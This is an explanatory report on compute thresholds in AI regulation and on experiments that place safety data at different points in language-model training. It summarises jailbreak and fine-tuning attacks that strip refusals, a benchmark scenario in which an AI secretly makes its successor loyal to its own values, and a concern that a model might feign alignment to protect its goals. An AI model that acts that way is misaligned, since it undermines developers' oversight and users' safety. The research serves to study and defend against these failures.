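# Compute-based regulatory thresholds and training-time safety interventions

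## What is a compute threshold, and at which stages is a model made safe?

A compute threshold is a specified amount of computation used in training an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations. When a model's training exceeds the threshold, legal duties apply to the company behind it, or regulators may presume that the model is risky. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose AI model (one able to do a wide range of tasks) is presumed to pose "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while California's SB 53 sets the threshold for a "frontier model" at 10^26. Both thresholds depend on how much computing the developer did, not on which texts the model was trained on or their order. Researchers have separately run experiments that vary the texts and their order to test whether the finished model is safer. This raises the question of how much a rule based on operation counts can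 do for safety if safety depends partly on choices that don't change the count.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) performed during training. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for decimals. People often confuse this total with the speed of the hardware, which is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that rate. The same chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

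For language models there is a simple way to estimate the total. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, and its training text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token the model makes a prediction, which costs about two operations per parameter. The training program then works backwards from the error to adjust the parameters, which costs about four more. Hence:

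C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for large dense models, which use every parameter to process every token. By this formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.67 × 10^13, or almost exactly 10^25 FLOP.

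That example uses 167 tokens per parameter, which is not unusual. According to *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), roughly 20 tokens per parameter makes the best use of a fixed amount of training compute, but recent commercial systems use hundreds or thousands because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run afterwards. A developer who kept to 20 would reach the same 10^25 FLOP with a much larger model, which would have about 290 billion parameters and be trained on 5.8 trillion tokens.

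A developer can also estimate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that peak they reached. The two methods can be roughly checked against each other for Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives both the token counts and the machine time. The 32-billion-parameter model went through 5.5 trillion tokens in its main run, so the formula based on parameters and tokens gives about 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. The run used 512 Nvidia H100 chips for 9.5 days and then 1,024 for another 35. At their rated peak of 989 trillion operations per second, those chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations. The two figures agree if the chips averaged 30% of their peak, which is within the usual range of 20% to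 60% given in *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

According to the European Commission, training compute is a practical measure because it combines the number of parameters and the amount of data into one figure that providers can calculate fairly easily, so the law needs one threshold instead of two. Companies also reserve chips and money for a large run well in advance, so they know roughly how many operations it will take before training begins. They can't test the model's capabilities until the model exists.

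Heim and Koessler list further advantages of compute thresholds. A cloud company can confirm how much compute a customer used without looking at the customer's data or design. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold but keeps the same methods ends up with a weaker model. Cost also rises in proportion to compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, assuming a chip rental price they acknowledge is optimistic. Universities and small firms therefore mostly stay below the threshold.

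Compute thresholds make sense only if training compute affects what models can do. The evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, the regular relationships researchers have found between training compute and a model's loss, which is its error in predicting the next token. Erben and colleagues reproduce a chart of 231 language models in which larger training runs reach lower loss. A model with lower loss usually does better at practical tasks. A more capable model can do more harm if misused, and more damage when it fails because more people rely on it.

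The argument therefore links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that every link is imprecise. Larger models have done worse on some tasks, and the risk from a capability depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. They call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and would use thresholds only as an initial filter, to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The safety measures required would then depend on tests of the model itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes much the same position and warns against using compute thresholds to make high-stakes decisions directly.

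The link between compute and capability has also weakened since lawmakers wrote the first thresholds. Erben and colleagues point to models that gain much of their skill after the main training run, or by doing more computation when they answer. According to them, compute still gives some indication of average performance across many tasks but is an unreliable guide to any single one. That is probably good enough for deciding which models need scrutiny, but it is a weaker basis for predicting whether a model has a particular dangerous skill.

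### The stages of training, and the safety work at each

Developers train a language model in stages, and they can do safety work at all of them.

**Pretraining** comes first and is usually by far the largest stage. The model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge and can continue almost any text, but does not reliably answer questions helpfully or refuse harmful ones.

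Safety work at this stage means changing the training text, most directly by filtering out harmful documents before training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of virology papers, which may make a model better at assisting with dangerous biology. Filtering at this scale is expensive and error-prone. It is also often unclear whether a document is harmful, since the same page on a disease can help both a vaccine researcher and someone trying to cause harm.

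Other techniques keep the subject matter and change how the model meets it:

- Rephrasing: the developer rewrites a harmful passage so that the topic remains but the harmful treatment of it does not.
- Added refusals: the developer inserts examples in which someone makes a dangerous request and the reply declines it, often with a reason.
- Tagging: the developer leaves the harmful passage in place and attaches a marker to it. The model learns to associate the marker with harmful text, and software can later use that association to steer the model's output away from such text.

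**Mid-training** comes next and uses a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically one that mixes specialised material such as code and mathematics with ordinary pretraining text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of "annealing-style" phases. Annealing means making gradually smaller adjustments to the parameters as training nears its end. For Olmo 3, this stage used 100 billion tokens, and a further 50 or 100 billion, depending on model size, taught the model to handle long documents.

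Mid-training and post-training now overlap. The Olmo team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, which developers would once have left for post-training, in the mid-training mix. Developers can also filter, rephrase or tag data for safety during mid-training, or add refusals. This is much cheaper than doing so in pretraining because there is less data to process, with Olmo 3's mid-training mix about a sixtieth the size of its pretraining data.

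**Post-training** turns the base model into something people can use. It normally begins with instruction tuning, where the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, which can include refusals. Many developers, including the Olmo team, then train the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and the training program rewards some of them. The reward may come from human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct.

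A chatbot's familiar refusals have mostly come from this stage. But human approval is a flawed measure of good behaviour, as Bengio and colleagues explain, and models that learn from it sometimes flatter the user. In adversarial training, developers look for prompts that get past the model's refusals and train the model to resist them. Attackers keep finding new ones, and one public effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Another technique, unlearning, is meant to suppress knowledge of a dangerous field after the model has acquired it, but researchers have so far struggled to make the suppression hold. Companies also place filters around the finished model to screen its inputs and outputs, but these don't change the model itself.

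The stages differ greatly in size. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that Olmo 3's post-training used 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the total. Post-training took a larger share of the time, about 9 days compared with 47 for everything before it, partly because the team ran each step several times with different settings. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Meta's large model Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pretraining, whereas the Chinese company DeepSeek spent about 20% of the budget for its reasoning model R1 on post-training.

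A stage that uses a small share of the training operations can still change a model a great deal. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pretraining can raise capability as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. The number of operations in a stage is therefore a poor measure of how much that stage changes the model, even for capability alone.

### What a model can do, and what it tends to do

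Capability is what a model can do when someone makes a serious effort to elicit it. Tendency, which researchers often call propensity, is what the model does when it has the choice. Bengio and colleagues make the same distinction when they define misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. A highly capable model can still be well behaved, and the same is not guaranteed of a fairly weak model, which may comply with any request.

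How easily a model's safeguards can be bypassed depends partly on the stage at which they were added. Suppose one developer filters dangerous virology out of the pretraining data, while another leaves it in and trains the model to refuse questions about it. Neither model helps a user who asks plainly for help with a pathogen. The user might then try a jailbreak, such as putting the request in Morse code or Swahili, or splitting it into parts that look innocent. Such jailbreaks have worked on many models, though most current models resist the known versions. The second model may now answer because it still has the knowledge, while the first has much less to reveal. Researchers measure this vulnerability by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests a model complies with in a test.

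Further training can also remove a safeguard. For example, someone with a copy of the model can fine-tune it to stop refusing. Researchers also test the effects of benign fine-tuning, which is further training on harmless data by someone who doesn't intend to weaken safeguards. Persistence is the extent to which an earlier effect survives such later training.

The techniques target different properties of a model. Filtering is mainly meant to limit capability, and Bengio and colleagues judge that it works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. Added refusals, tagging and most post-training are meant to change tendency. Rephrasing falls somewhere between, depending on how much of the dangerous detail the rewritten passage keeps. Training compute has a track record only as a rough guide to capability. The argument for using it to measure risk rests on the assumption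 that more capable models are more dangerous, and provides little information about how a model of a given capability will respond to harmful requests.

The estimate C ≈ 6 × P × D does not depend on what the tokens contain or on their order. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) keeps the data sources and interventions fixed and changes only the start time, the share of pretraining tokens already used when the interventions begin: 0%, 20% or 60%. In a run like the earlier example, with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens, the interventions would begin at the first token, after 3.3 trillion tokens or after 10 trillion. All three runs would come to 10^25 FLOP. A run with no safety work would have the same total, provided that the developer replaced each document filtered from the other runs with text of the same length.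 Rephrasing and writing refusals take some additional compute when another model produces the text, and the counting rules determine whether that compute belongs in the legal total.

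## Does it matter when safety data enters pretraining?

Sam and colleagues varied the start time, but they took the interventions from an earlier project by largely the same group at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) turned harmful web pages into several kinds of teaching material and used it to pretrain a model with 1.7 billion parameters. They tested only one start time, the first token, but they measured how much each intervention helps. The timing results are hard to interpret without those measurements.

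### The interventions and what each one adds

The pipeline first gives every document a safety score, from 0 for harmless text to 5 for the most harmful. Maini and colleagues had a GPT-4 model score about 10,000 web pages. They then scored the rest with two smaller classifiers: a 7-billion-parameter language model given the same written instructions, and a text classifier trained on the GPT-4 scores. Each document kept the higher of its two scores, because they would rather flag a harmless page than miss a harmful one. Automatic scoring makes some strange mistakes. For example, one model they tried gave an article about motorised sunglasses a 4 for self-harm and radiation exposure.

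The treatment depends on the score:

- Rephrasing, for scores 1 to 3: an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrites the page in one of 12 formats, such as a podcast or a classroom lecture, and adds context about the harm. A page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth became a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. This step produced more than 100 billion tokens.
- Refusals, for scores 4 and 5: a language model turns the page into a dialogue that ends in a reasoned refusal, sometimes with the offer of an alternative.
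- Moral education: the Llama model rewrites the refusal dialogues as ordinary web articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- Tagging: software inserts a special marker at random positions in harmful text, at a rate of 5% of its length, and never in safe text.

The marker becomes useful when the model generates text. A language model normally picks each token at random from the most likely candidates. Beam search instead keeps several partial answers going and ranks them by their total probability. SafeBeam, which Maini and colleagues designed, adds a safety check to beam search. It extends each partial answer by one token and computes the probability that the marker comes next. It then discards the half of the partial answers with the highest marker probability and keeps the most probable of the rest.

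To find out what each kind of data contributes, Maini and colleagues compared models pretrained on progressively richer mixes. All the models then received the same instruction tuning, which included refusal examples, followed by benign fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table shows attack success rates after the GSM8K fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate | Average on nine capability benchmarks |
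|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only text with score 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Score-0 text and rephrased text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| Score-0 text, rephrased text and refusals | 25.1% | not reported |
| Score-0 text, rephrased text, refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Filtering alone made the model less safe. The model trained only on the safest text complied with 5 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the one trained on raw web text. Maini and colleagues explain this by saying that a model never exposed to harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. (Filtering out a single field of dangerous knowledge, as O'Brien and colleagues did in *Deep Ignorance* in 2025, has a different aim.) All the other additions lowered the rate, and tags with SafeBeam reduced it to 8.4%, the headline figure of *Safety Pretraining*. Capability hardly changed. The paper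 is inconsistent about over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Its introduction reports a modest increase, while its evaluation on 300 harmless but sensitive requests found none.

The benefit of safety pretraining was visible only at some stages. Before instruction tuning, the ordinary model completed 44% of harmful prompts and the safety-pretrained model completed 11%. Right after instruction tuning, both were close to zero. The gap reappeared when the team fine-tuned the models on mathematics. A developer who tested only at the end of post-training would have seen little benefit from the safety pretraining.

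### Starting at 0%, 20% or 60%

Sam and colleagues pretrained four models of the same size and design on 600 billion tokens of educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Each model saw only safe text until its start time, when the interventions began and continued to the end of pretraining. One model received them from the first token, another after 120 billion tokens (20%) and another after 360 billion (60%). The fourth, labelled 100%, saw only safe text throughout, so it is a filtered model like the score-0 model in the table above. None of the four saw raw web text, so the experiment compares start times with one another and with filtering, but not with an ordinary model.

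The team tested each model first as a base model, then after instruction tuning that included refusals, and finally after one pass of training on GSM8K. The first test checked whether the base model would continue a harmful text when given its opening. The later tests used four standard collections of harmful requests. At each stage, the team generated answers with both SafeBeam and standard decoding, which here means sampling from the ten most likely tokens.

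A harder test used GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of characters to append to a harmful request. It adjusts the string over 500 steps to make the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with "Sure".

| Test | Safest start time, standard decoding | Safest start time, SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After instruction tuning | 20% to 60% | 0% |
| After benign fine-tuning | about 20% | 0% |
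| GCG attack | no clear difference | 20% or 60% |

Sam and colleagues chart the attack success rates without printing the values, but the axes show their rough size. The axis ends at 6% for instruction-tuned models and at 60% for models after the mathematics fine-tuning. As in the earlier project, instruction tuning hid most of the differences between models and benign fine-tuning revealed them. The filtered model was the least safe base model under standard decoding, which fits Maini and colleagues' finding for their score-0 model.

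The evidence is weak that, after benign fine-tuning, introducing safety data 20% of the way through pretraining works better than including it from the start (0%). The paper's text says a start at roughly 20% is best under standard decoding, but the caption of the corresponding chart says 0% or 20%.

The first version of the paper, from January 2026, said in its abstract that earlier interventions generally produce more robust models. The February revision finds no single best time. Starting between 20% and 60% of the way through pretraining is often best under standard decoding, while starting at 0% is best under SafeBeam. The revision is closer to the data, since even the January charts had the middle start times ahead on two of the three standard tests. It also means that the practical advice depends on how the developer will generate text from the finished model, which is decided after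 training.

The GCG result doesn't fit the rest of the SafeBeam column. The model that started at 0% wasn't the most resistant to this optimised attack, though it should have been if early tagging gives the strongest association between marker and harm. Sam and colleagues call the result surprising.

Starting early did little to reduce usefulness. On harmless requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, models with an earlier start complied slightly more often under standard decoding. Under SafeBeam they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more often helpful. The capability averages were 37.2% for a start at 0%, 36.7% at 20%, 35.6% at 60% and 36.1% for the filtered model. Maini and colleagues used a different set of benchmarks, so their averages can't be compared directly with these. The spread of 1.6 points is small, but the results count against the worry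 that safety data at the very beginning would limit the model's capabilities.

Sam and colleagues also examined the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to separate two kinds of input using only those activations. They fitted each probe on 500 safe and 500 unsafe passages and tested it on others. With tags in the data, the model that started at 0% separated safe and unsafe text most cleanly. Without tags, earlier starts helped only slightly. The pattern was similar in the first, middle and last layers, and separation was best in the last.

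So the model that best distinguished harmful text internally was not the one that behaved most safely under standard decoding. A model can represent the difference and still produce the harmful continuation. SafeBeam directly uses what the model has learned about harmful text, which probably explains why the probe results agree with the SafeBeam results but not with the others.

### Timing or amount?

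An earlier start also means more intervention data. The model that started at 0% trained on the treated mix for 600 billion tokens, the one that started at 20% for 480 billion, and the one that started at 60% for 240 billion. If rephrased text and refusals make up a constant share of that mix, the model that started at 0% trained on two and a half times as much of them as the model that started at 60%. Sam and colleagues list this as a limitation in the January version, and reply in the revision that the effects are not monotonic in the amount of intervention data. If more of it always made a model safer, the model that started at 0% would have been the safest on every test, and under standard decoding it was not.

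That reply rules out the simplest alternative explanation. But there could still be a best amount of synthetic dialogue, beyond which more of it crowds out something useful, and the models that started at 20% and 60% could just have been closer to that amount. The reply is weaker for SafeBeam, because the model with the most tagged text was also the safest on three of the four tests. Practice with the marker could explain that result even if the beginning of training has no special role.

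A cleaner experiment would give every model the same number of intervention tokens and change only their position. It would also include a model that gets safety data early and then none, and another that gets it only in the last few percent of pretraining. In Sam and colleagues' design, all three treated models end pretraining on the same data mix, and the latest start still leaves 40% of pretraining for the interventions. Their results address how long a model should train on safe text before the interventions begin, but don't show whether safety work could wait until mid-training.

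It's also unclear how much of the difference is due to chance. Two pretraining runs on identical data produce somewhat different models if their random starting values differ. Sam and colleagues don't state how many times they pretrained each model. One caption mentions five training runs, but the appendix describes five rounds of sampling answers and five fits of the linear probe, which could all come from a single model. Each pretraining run used 32 Nvidia H100 chips for six to seven days, or about 5,000 chip-hours, so they probably pretrained only one model per start time. If so, each shaded band on the charts reflects variation in one model's answers, and a small difference between two start times could disappear in a second run.

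### Text about AI, inserted throughout or at the end

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested adding safety data much later in training, using a different kind of data and larger models. They worry that models trained on the large amount of fiction and commentary about AI systems that deceive people or seize power may behave the same way when a prompt casts them as AI assistants. The team pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then mid-trained them on 50 billion more tokens. For some models, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and takes either the aligned or the misaligned option. The documents were written as news articles, research papers, textbook chapters and science fiction.

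The test consists of 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. Tice and colleagues counted how often each base model chose the misaligned action. They separated the scenarios drawn from articles, which resembled situations covered in the synthetic documents, from those drawn from textbooks, which had no matching documents.

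| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misaligned-AI documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus aligned-AI documents | 9% | 6% |

The fall to 6% on textbook scenarios matters most, because simply memorising the right answers from matching documents wouldn't have produced it. Filtering helped here, unlike in the experiment with harmful web pages, but much less than adding good examples. Many of the aligned documents describe an AI that considers the misaligned option and rejects it, so they present the bad behaviour along with a reason to avoid it. The rephrased pages and refusals of Maini and colleagues do much the same.

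To study timing, Tice and colleagues inserted synthetic documents throughout training, only during mid-training, or only in an extra billion tokens at the end. Inserting them throughout took about 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, while the two later variants used the same 500 million. The team calls the extra billion tokens the final 1% of training, though by token count they are closer to 0.2%.

In the base models, aligned documents lowered misalignment more when they were inserted later, and misaligned documents raised it more. The smaller amount of text had a greater effect than the larger amount, which is the opposite of what Sam and colleagues' critics would predict if amount were decisive. The comparison between mid-training and the final stretch holds the amount constant, but the documents made up about 1% of the mid-training mix and half of the final billion tokens, so concentration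 may matter as much as position.

The advantage of late insertion disappeared after post-training. After the same instruction tuning and preference training, the model with aligned documents throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model that received them only at the very end. Each figure comes from one pretraining run, and the error bars cover only differences in prompt wording, so a two-point gap is too small to rank the two approaches. Still, late insertion came close to the result of insertion throughout with less than a tenth of the synthetic data. The documents also still had an effect after post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model that had aligned documents throughout chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had none.

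When Tice and colleagues spread misaligned documents throughout training, the model was less misaligned after post-training than one that had never seen them. Adding the documents late could cause an increase in misalignment that post-training did not remove. Drawing on other research, the team suggests that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to identify and suppress in post-training, but they say they have no clear explanation for several of their timing results.

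Late insertion also reduced capability less than including the documents throughout. Across seven benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 49%, the two late-insertion models 47%, and the model with documents throughout 45%. Part of that last model's drop may come from the reshuffled order of its training data. The larger benefit for developers is that they can retry a failed late insertion without repeating the expensive part of pretraining.

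The choice of text mattered at least as much as when it was added. Tice and colleagues also tried mid-training on public-domain stories edited to include a kind AI companion, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn*. These stories had far less effect than the documents about high-stakes decisions, so not all friendly text about AI works well, even when it is added at the right time.

In the two timing experiments, Sam and colleagues count how often a model helps with harmful requests, while Tice and colleagues measure what a model predicts an AI assistant will do when the assistant's power or survival is at stake. The first kind of behaviour may benefit from a long period of practice, and the second from a short, late correction. Neither experiment supports the rule that earlier is always better.

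### Pretraining compared with fine-tuning

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues examined whether safety data has more effect in pretraining than in later fine-tuning. As Maini and colleagues describe it, the method conditions pretraining on scores for how well each text matches human preferences, so that the model learns to associate text with its score. In models of around 100 million parameters, this led to less toxic output than adding the preferences by fine-tuning. Tagging harmful passages developed from the same idea.

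Maini and colleagues made a similar comparison with their tags. The attack success rate after benign fine-tuning was about 8% when the tags were in pretraining and about 30% when they first appeared in instruction tuning. They conclude that a model has to form the association early for it to last.

Some of that gap probably comes from other differences in pretraining. The 8% matches the result for the complete pipeline, which includes rephrased text, refusals and moral education, whereas the other model began with standard pretraining. A fairer comparison is between each result and the result for the same data without tags. On that basis, tags and SafeBeam lowered the rate from 20.0% to about 8% in the pretraining case and from 38.8% to about 30% in the fine-tuning case, reductions of roughly 12 and 9 points. The reduction is still larger with pretraining, and much larger in relative terms,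 but the effect of the tags' timing may be smaller than the gap between 8% and 30%.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, proposed a more intrusive form of tagging called Safety Reflection Pretraining. They divide pretraining documents into passages of up to about 100 words and insert a short verdict from a small classifier after each one, either safe or unsafe with a category of harm. They also add a stop signal after each unsafe verdict, so the model learns to break off when its own output turns harmful. Instruction tuning then uses the same format, and the finished model checks its answers as it writes them.

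The team pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and tested them against four kinds of attack: an optimised prompt, a reply the attacker had already begun with words such as "Sure, here is", benign fine-tuning and deliberately harmful fine-tuning. Models with reflections resisted all four better than a model with standard pretraining and ordinary safety tuning. They also resisted the first two, which leave the model's parameters unchanged, better than SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues released.

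These results are weak evidence about timing because Li and colleagues compared models with and without reflections, and the reflections were used in both pretraining and instruction tuning. Part of the improvement may come from instruction tuning. A more relevant finding is that models with reflections in pretraining were better at classifying text as safe or unsafe than models whose safety training came only afterwards, which agrees with Sam and colleagues' linear probe results.

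Li and colleagues also built an artificial setting that helps explain why filtering can disappoint. Its training text describes drugs and their effects, and the only forbidden knowledge is which drug to use to cause a harmful outcome. A statement that a drug causes heart failure is allowed, because patients need to know about side effects. The team trained models with 135 million parameters on about 2.5 billion tokens of this text. The table shows the results for two attacks and for ordinary questions.

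| Treatment of the data | Attack success, reply begun by attacker | Attack success, after benign fine-tuning | Accuracy on safe questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden statements removed | 30.6% | 43.2% | about 73% |
| Forbidden statements rewritten with warnings | 43.0% | 62.0% | not reported in the text |
| All mention of harmful outcomes removed | near zero | near zero | 53.9% |
| Forbidden statements removed, reflections added | 7.6% | 2.2% | 75.0% |

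Removing the forbidden statements did not stop the model from reversing the permitted ones. It had read that the drug causes heart failure, so under attack it could name the drug when asked how to cause heart failure. The abstract of *Beyond Safe Data* describes this as composing harmless knowledge into unsafe behaviour. Changing when safety data enters pretraining would not fix this, because every sentence in the data is already safe.

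Rewriting worked poorly in the artificial setting, although rephrasing had helped in Maini and colleagues' experiments. The rewritten statements called the outcome dangerous but apparently kept the link between drug and harm, which was all an attacker needed. Rephrased web pages seldom depend on a single fact in this way. The artificial models are also tiny, and one accuracy figure from a world of invented rules is weak evidence of how much useful knowledge real filtering would remove.

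### Why timing might matter

The most common explanation is that late safety training is shallow. Earlier research found that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, where a refusal begins, and leaves the model able to continue a harmful answer. Maini and colleagues suggest that later training can remove superficial harmful behaviour but not what the model has learned more deeply. This would explain why all their models looked equally safe after instruction tuning but differed in safety after a little training on mathematics. It doesn't explain why Sam and colleagues' models did better when safety data was introduced after some delay.

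One suggested explanation for why safety data works better from 20% of the way through pretraining than from the start is that a model benefits from learning general language and facts first, just as children learn arithmetic before they learn about wars. A model that can already read well may understand the point of a rephrased passage, whereas at the first token it can only learn word patterns. But in a pretraining run of 600 billion tokens, a model learns basic language long before the 120 billionth token. If this explanation is right, starting at 2% or 5% should work about as well as starting at 20%, but the experiment didn't include a model that started that early.

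Exposure to harmful text is a separate factor. The filtered models did badly in both Carnegie Mellon projects, and Tice and colleagues found that good examples worked better than removing bad ones. These results fit the idea that a model can reliably avoid harmful behaviour only after it has seen that behaviour presented as harmful. If so, timing matters only because a later start leaves less time to learn the distinction. This is consistent with the SafeBeam and linear probe results, where the earliest start did best in most tests.

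Recency could explain the base-model results of Tice and colleagues. The latest training data is diluted least by other text, so documents in the last billion tokens should affect a base model strongly. Their effect should also be the easiest for later training to weaken. Late insertion lost its lead after post-training, which is consistent with this explanation, but one run per condition is too few to confirm it.

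Tice and colleagues give another reason to add safety data before post-training. Some researchers worry that a model could acquire an unwanted goal early in post-training, recognise that further training would change that goal, and feign good behaviour to protect it. A model that enters post-training with roughly the right tendencies might never form such a goal. If so, developers have to add safety data before post-training starts, but how long before may not matter. The team did not test this, and their models are too weak to attempt that kind of deception.

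These explanations can all be true, but for some tests they imply conflicting schedules. The shallow-training account implies that safety data should enter pretraining early, the recency account that it should enter late, and the general-knowledge account that it should enter somewhere in between. A developer can't derive a schedule from them without knowing which effect is strongest in a model of the relevant size.

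### What holds at which size

At 1.7 billion parameters, there is good evidence that including refusals, rephrased text and moral education in pretraining makes a model safer after benign fine-tuning than using raw web text or filtering alone. The differences are large, and two papers report effects in the same direction, though they share authors, interventions and most of their tests. There is also fairly good evidence at this size that tags work better with SafeBeam when they are used from the start of pretraining. The best start time for standard decoding is much less certain, because the estimate of 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining is based on small differences between what were probably single runs.

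At 6.9 billion parameters, adding text about well-behaved AI to the training data clearly changes what a model predicts an AI assistant will do, and adding it late produces most of the effect. The evidence comes from one set of training runs and a multiple-choice test. The post-training was also simpler than that used at leading companies and included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks.

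Neither group claims to have dealt with the most serious misuse. Sam and colleagues used a broad list of harms such as harassment, fraud and violence, and they expect biological weapons and cyberattacks to need more work. A model's resistance to a harmful request in a single message is also weak evidence of how it would behave when acting over many steps with access to tools.

How the effects change with model size is an open question. Tice and colleagues cite evidence that the influence of pretraining grows with model size and the amount of data, which would make early choices more important in large systems. They also ask whether a fixed number of documents would be enough for a larger model or whether the number must grow with the training data. If a fixed number is enough, a small late addition could shift the behaviour of a very large model with almost no extra compute. Their models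 each took about 2 × 10^22 operations to train by the usual estimate, less than 1/400 of the EU's 10^25 threshold.

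## Do the effects of pretraining data last through later training?

A safeguard built into the pretraining data is more useful if it lasts through post-training and any fine-tuning by other people. But harmful data can have lasting effects too, and post-training may not remove them. Maini and colleagues found that their safety-pretrained models stayed safer than ordinary ones after some training on school mathematics, but the test was short and used harmless data.

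### Why refusals wear off

Doubts about doing safety work only in post-training go back to two studies by Qi and colleagues. Sam and colleagues cite both among their reasons for moving that work into pretraining. In the first study, from 2023, Qi's team fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than $0.20, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on popular harmless datasets also weakened refusals, but less so.

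The second study, from 2024, traced this to the fact that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. When the researchers started a base model's reply with a typical refusal phrase, the model usually went on to refuse, even though it had received no safety training. Later fine-tuning also affects the opening tokens most, so it can easily undo the change.

Qi and colleagues made refusals somewhat harder to undo by training on replies that start out harmful and then break off. Other researchers have since designed post-training methods to resist tampering. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers can consistently undo these methods too, within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer, where each step adjusts the parameters once after a batch of examples.

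Ji and colleagues gave a more general explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2025). They found that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining when fine-tuned further, a tendency they call elasticity. As *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises the finding, further fine-tuning rapidly erases behaviour from earlier fine-tuning, while behaviour from pretraining is far more robust.

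Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a compression program. The better the model predicts a text, the fewer bits a computer needs to store that text with the model's help. A model of limited size can't compress everything well, so the datasets it trains on compete for its capacity. Suppose a model has trained on a huge pretraining set and a small set of safety examples, and is then fine-tuned on a third set. As it fits the new data, it compresses the first two sets less well. Ji and colleagues derive that this loss is roughly inversely proportional to the size of each dataset, so it is far larger for the safety examples. For Olmo 3, the ratio of pretraining to post-training data was about 130 to 1.

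The derivation relies on an idealised model of training, so that ratio is only an illustration, but the experiments fit the theory. Fine-tuned behaviour faded quickly at first, then much more slowly once a model was back near its pretraining behaviour. The tendency to revert was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining data.

If early learning lasts longer, a developer could protect a skill by moving some of its training data earlier. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this on models with 135 million parameters. They pretrained the models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, mixing in anywhere from none to all of a collection of texts about music. They then post-trained every model on the music texts until it stopped improving, and fine-tuned it on chemistry. Right after post-training, all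 the models predicted music texts about equally well. After the chemistry fine-tuning, the models that had trained on more of the music texts during pretraining predicted music texts better.

Feng and colleagues then controlled for the amount of data, which Sam and colleagues had not done in their experiment on start times. Each model saw every music text once, in either pretraining or post-training. Moving more of the texts into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training but better after the later training on chemistry. Feng and colleagues conclude that a developer who cares about performance at both points should split the data between the two stages. They suggest that early exposure lets a model store a skill in specialised features that later training disturbs less.

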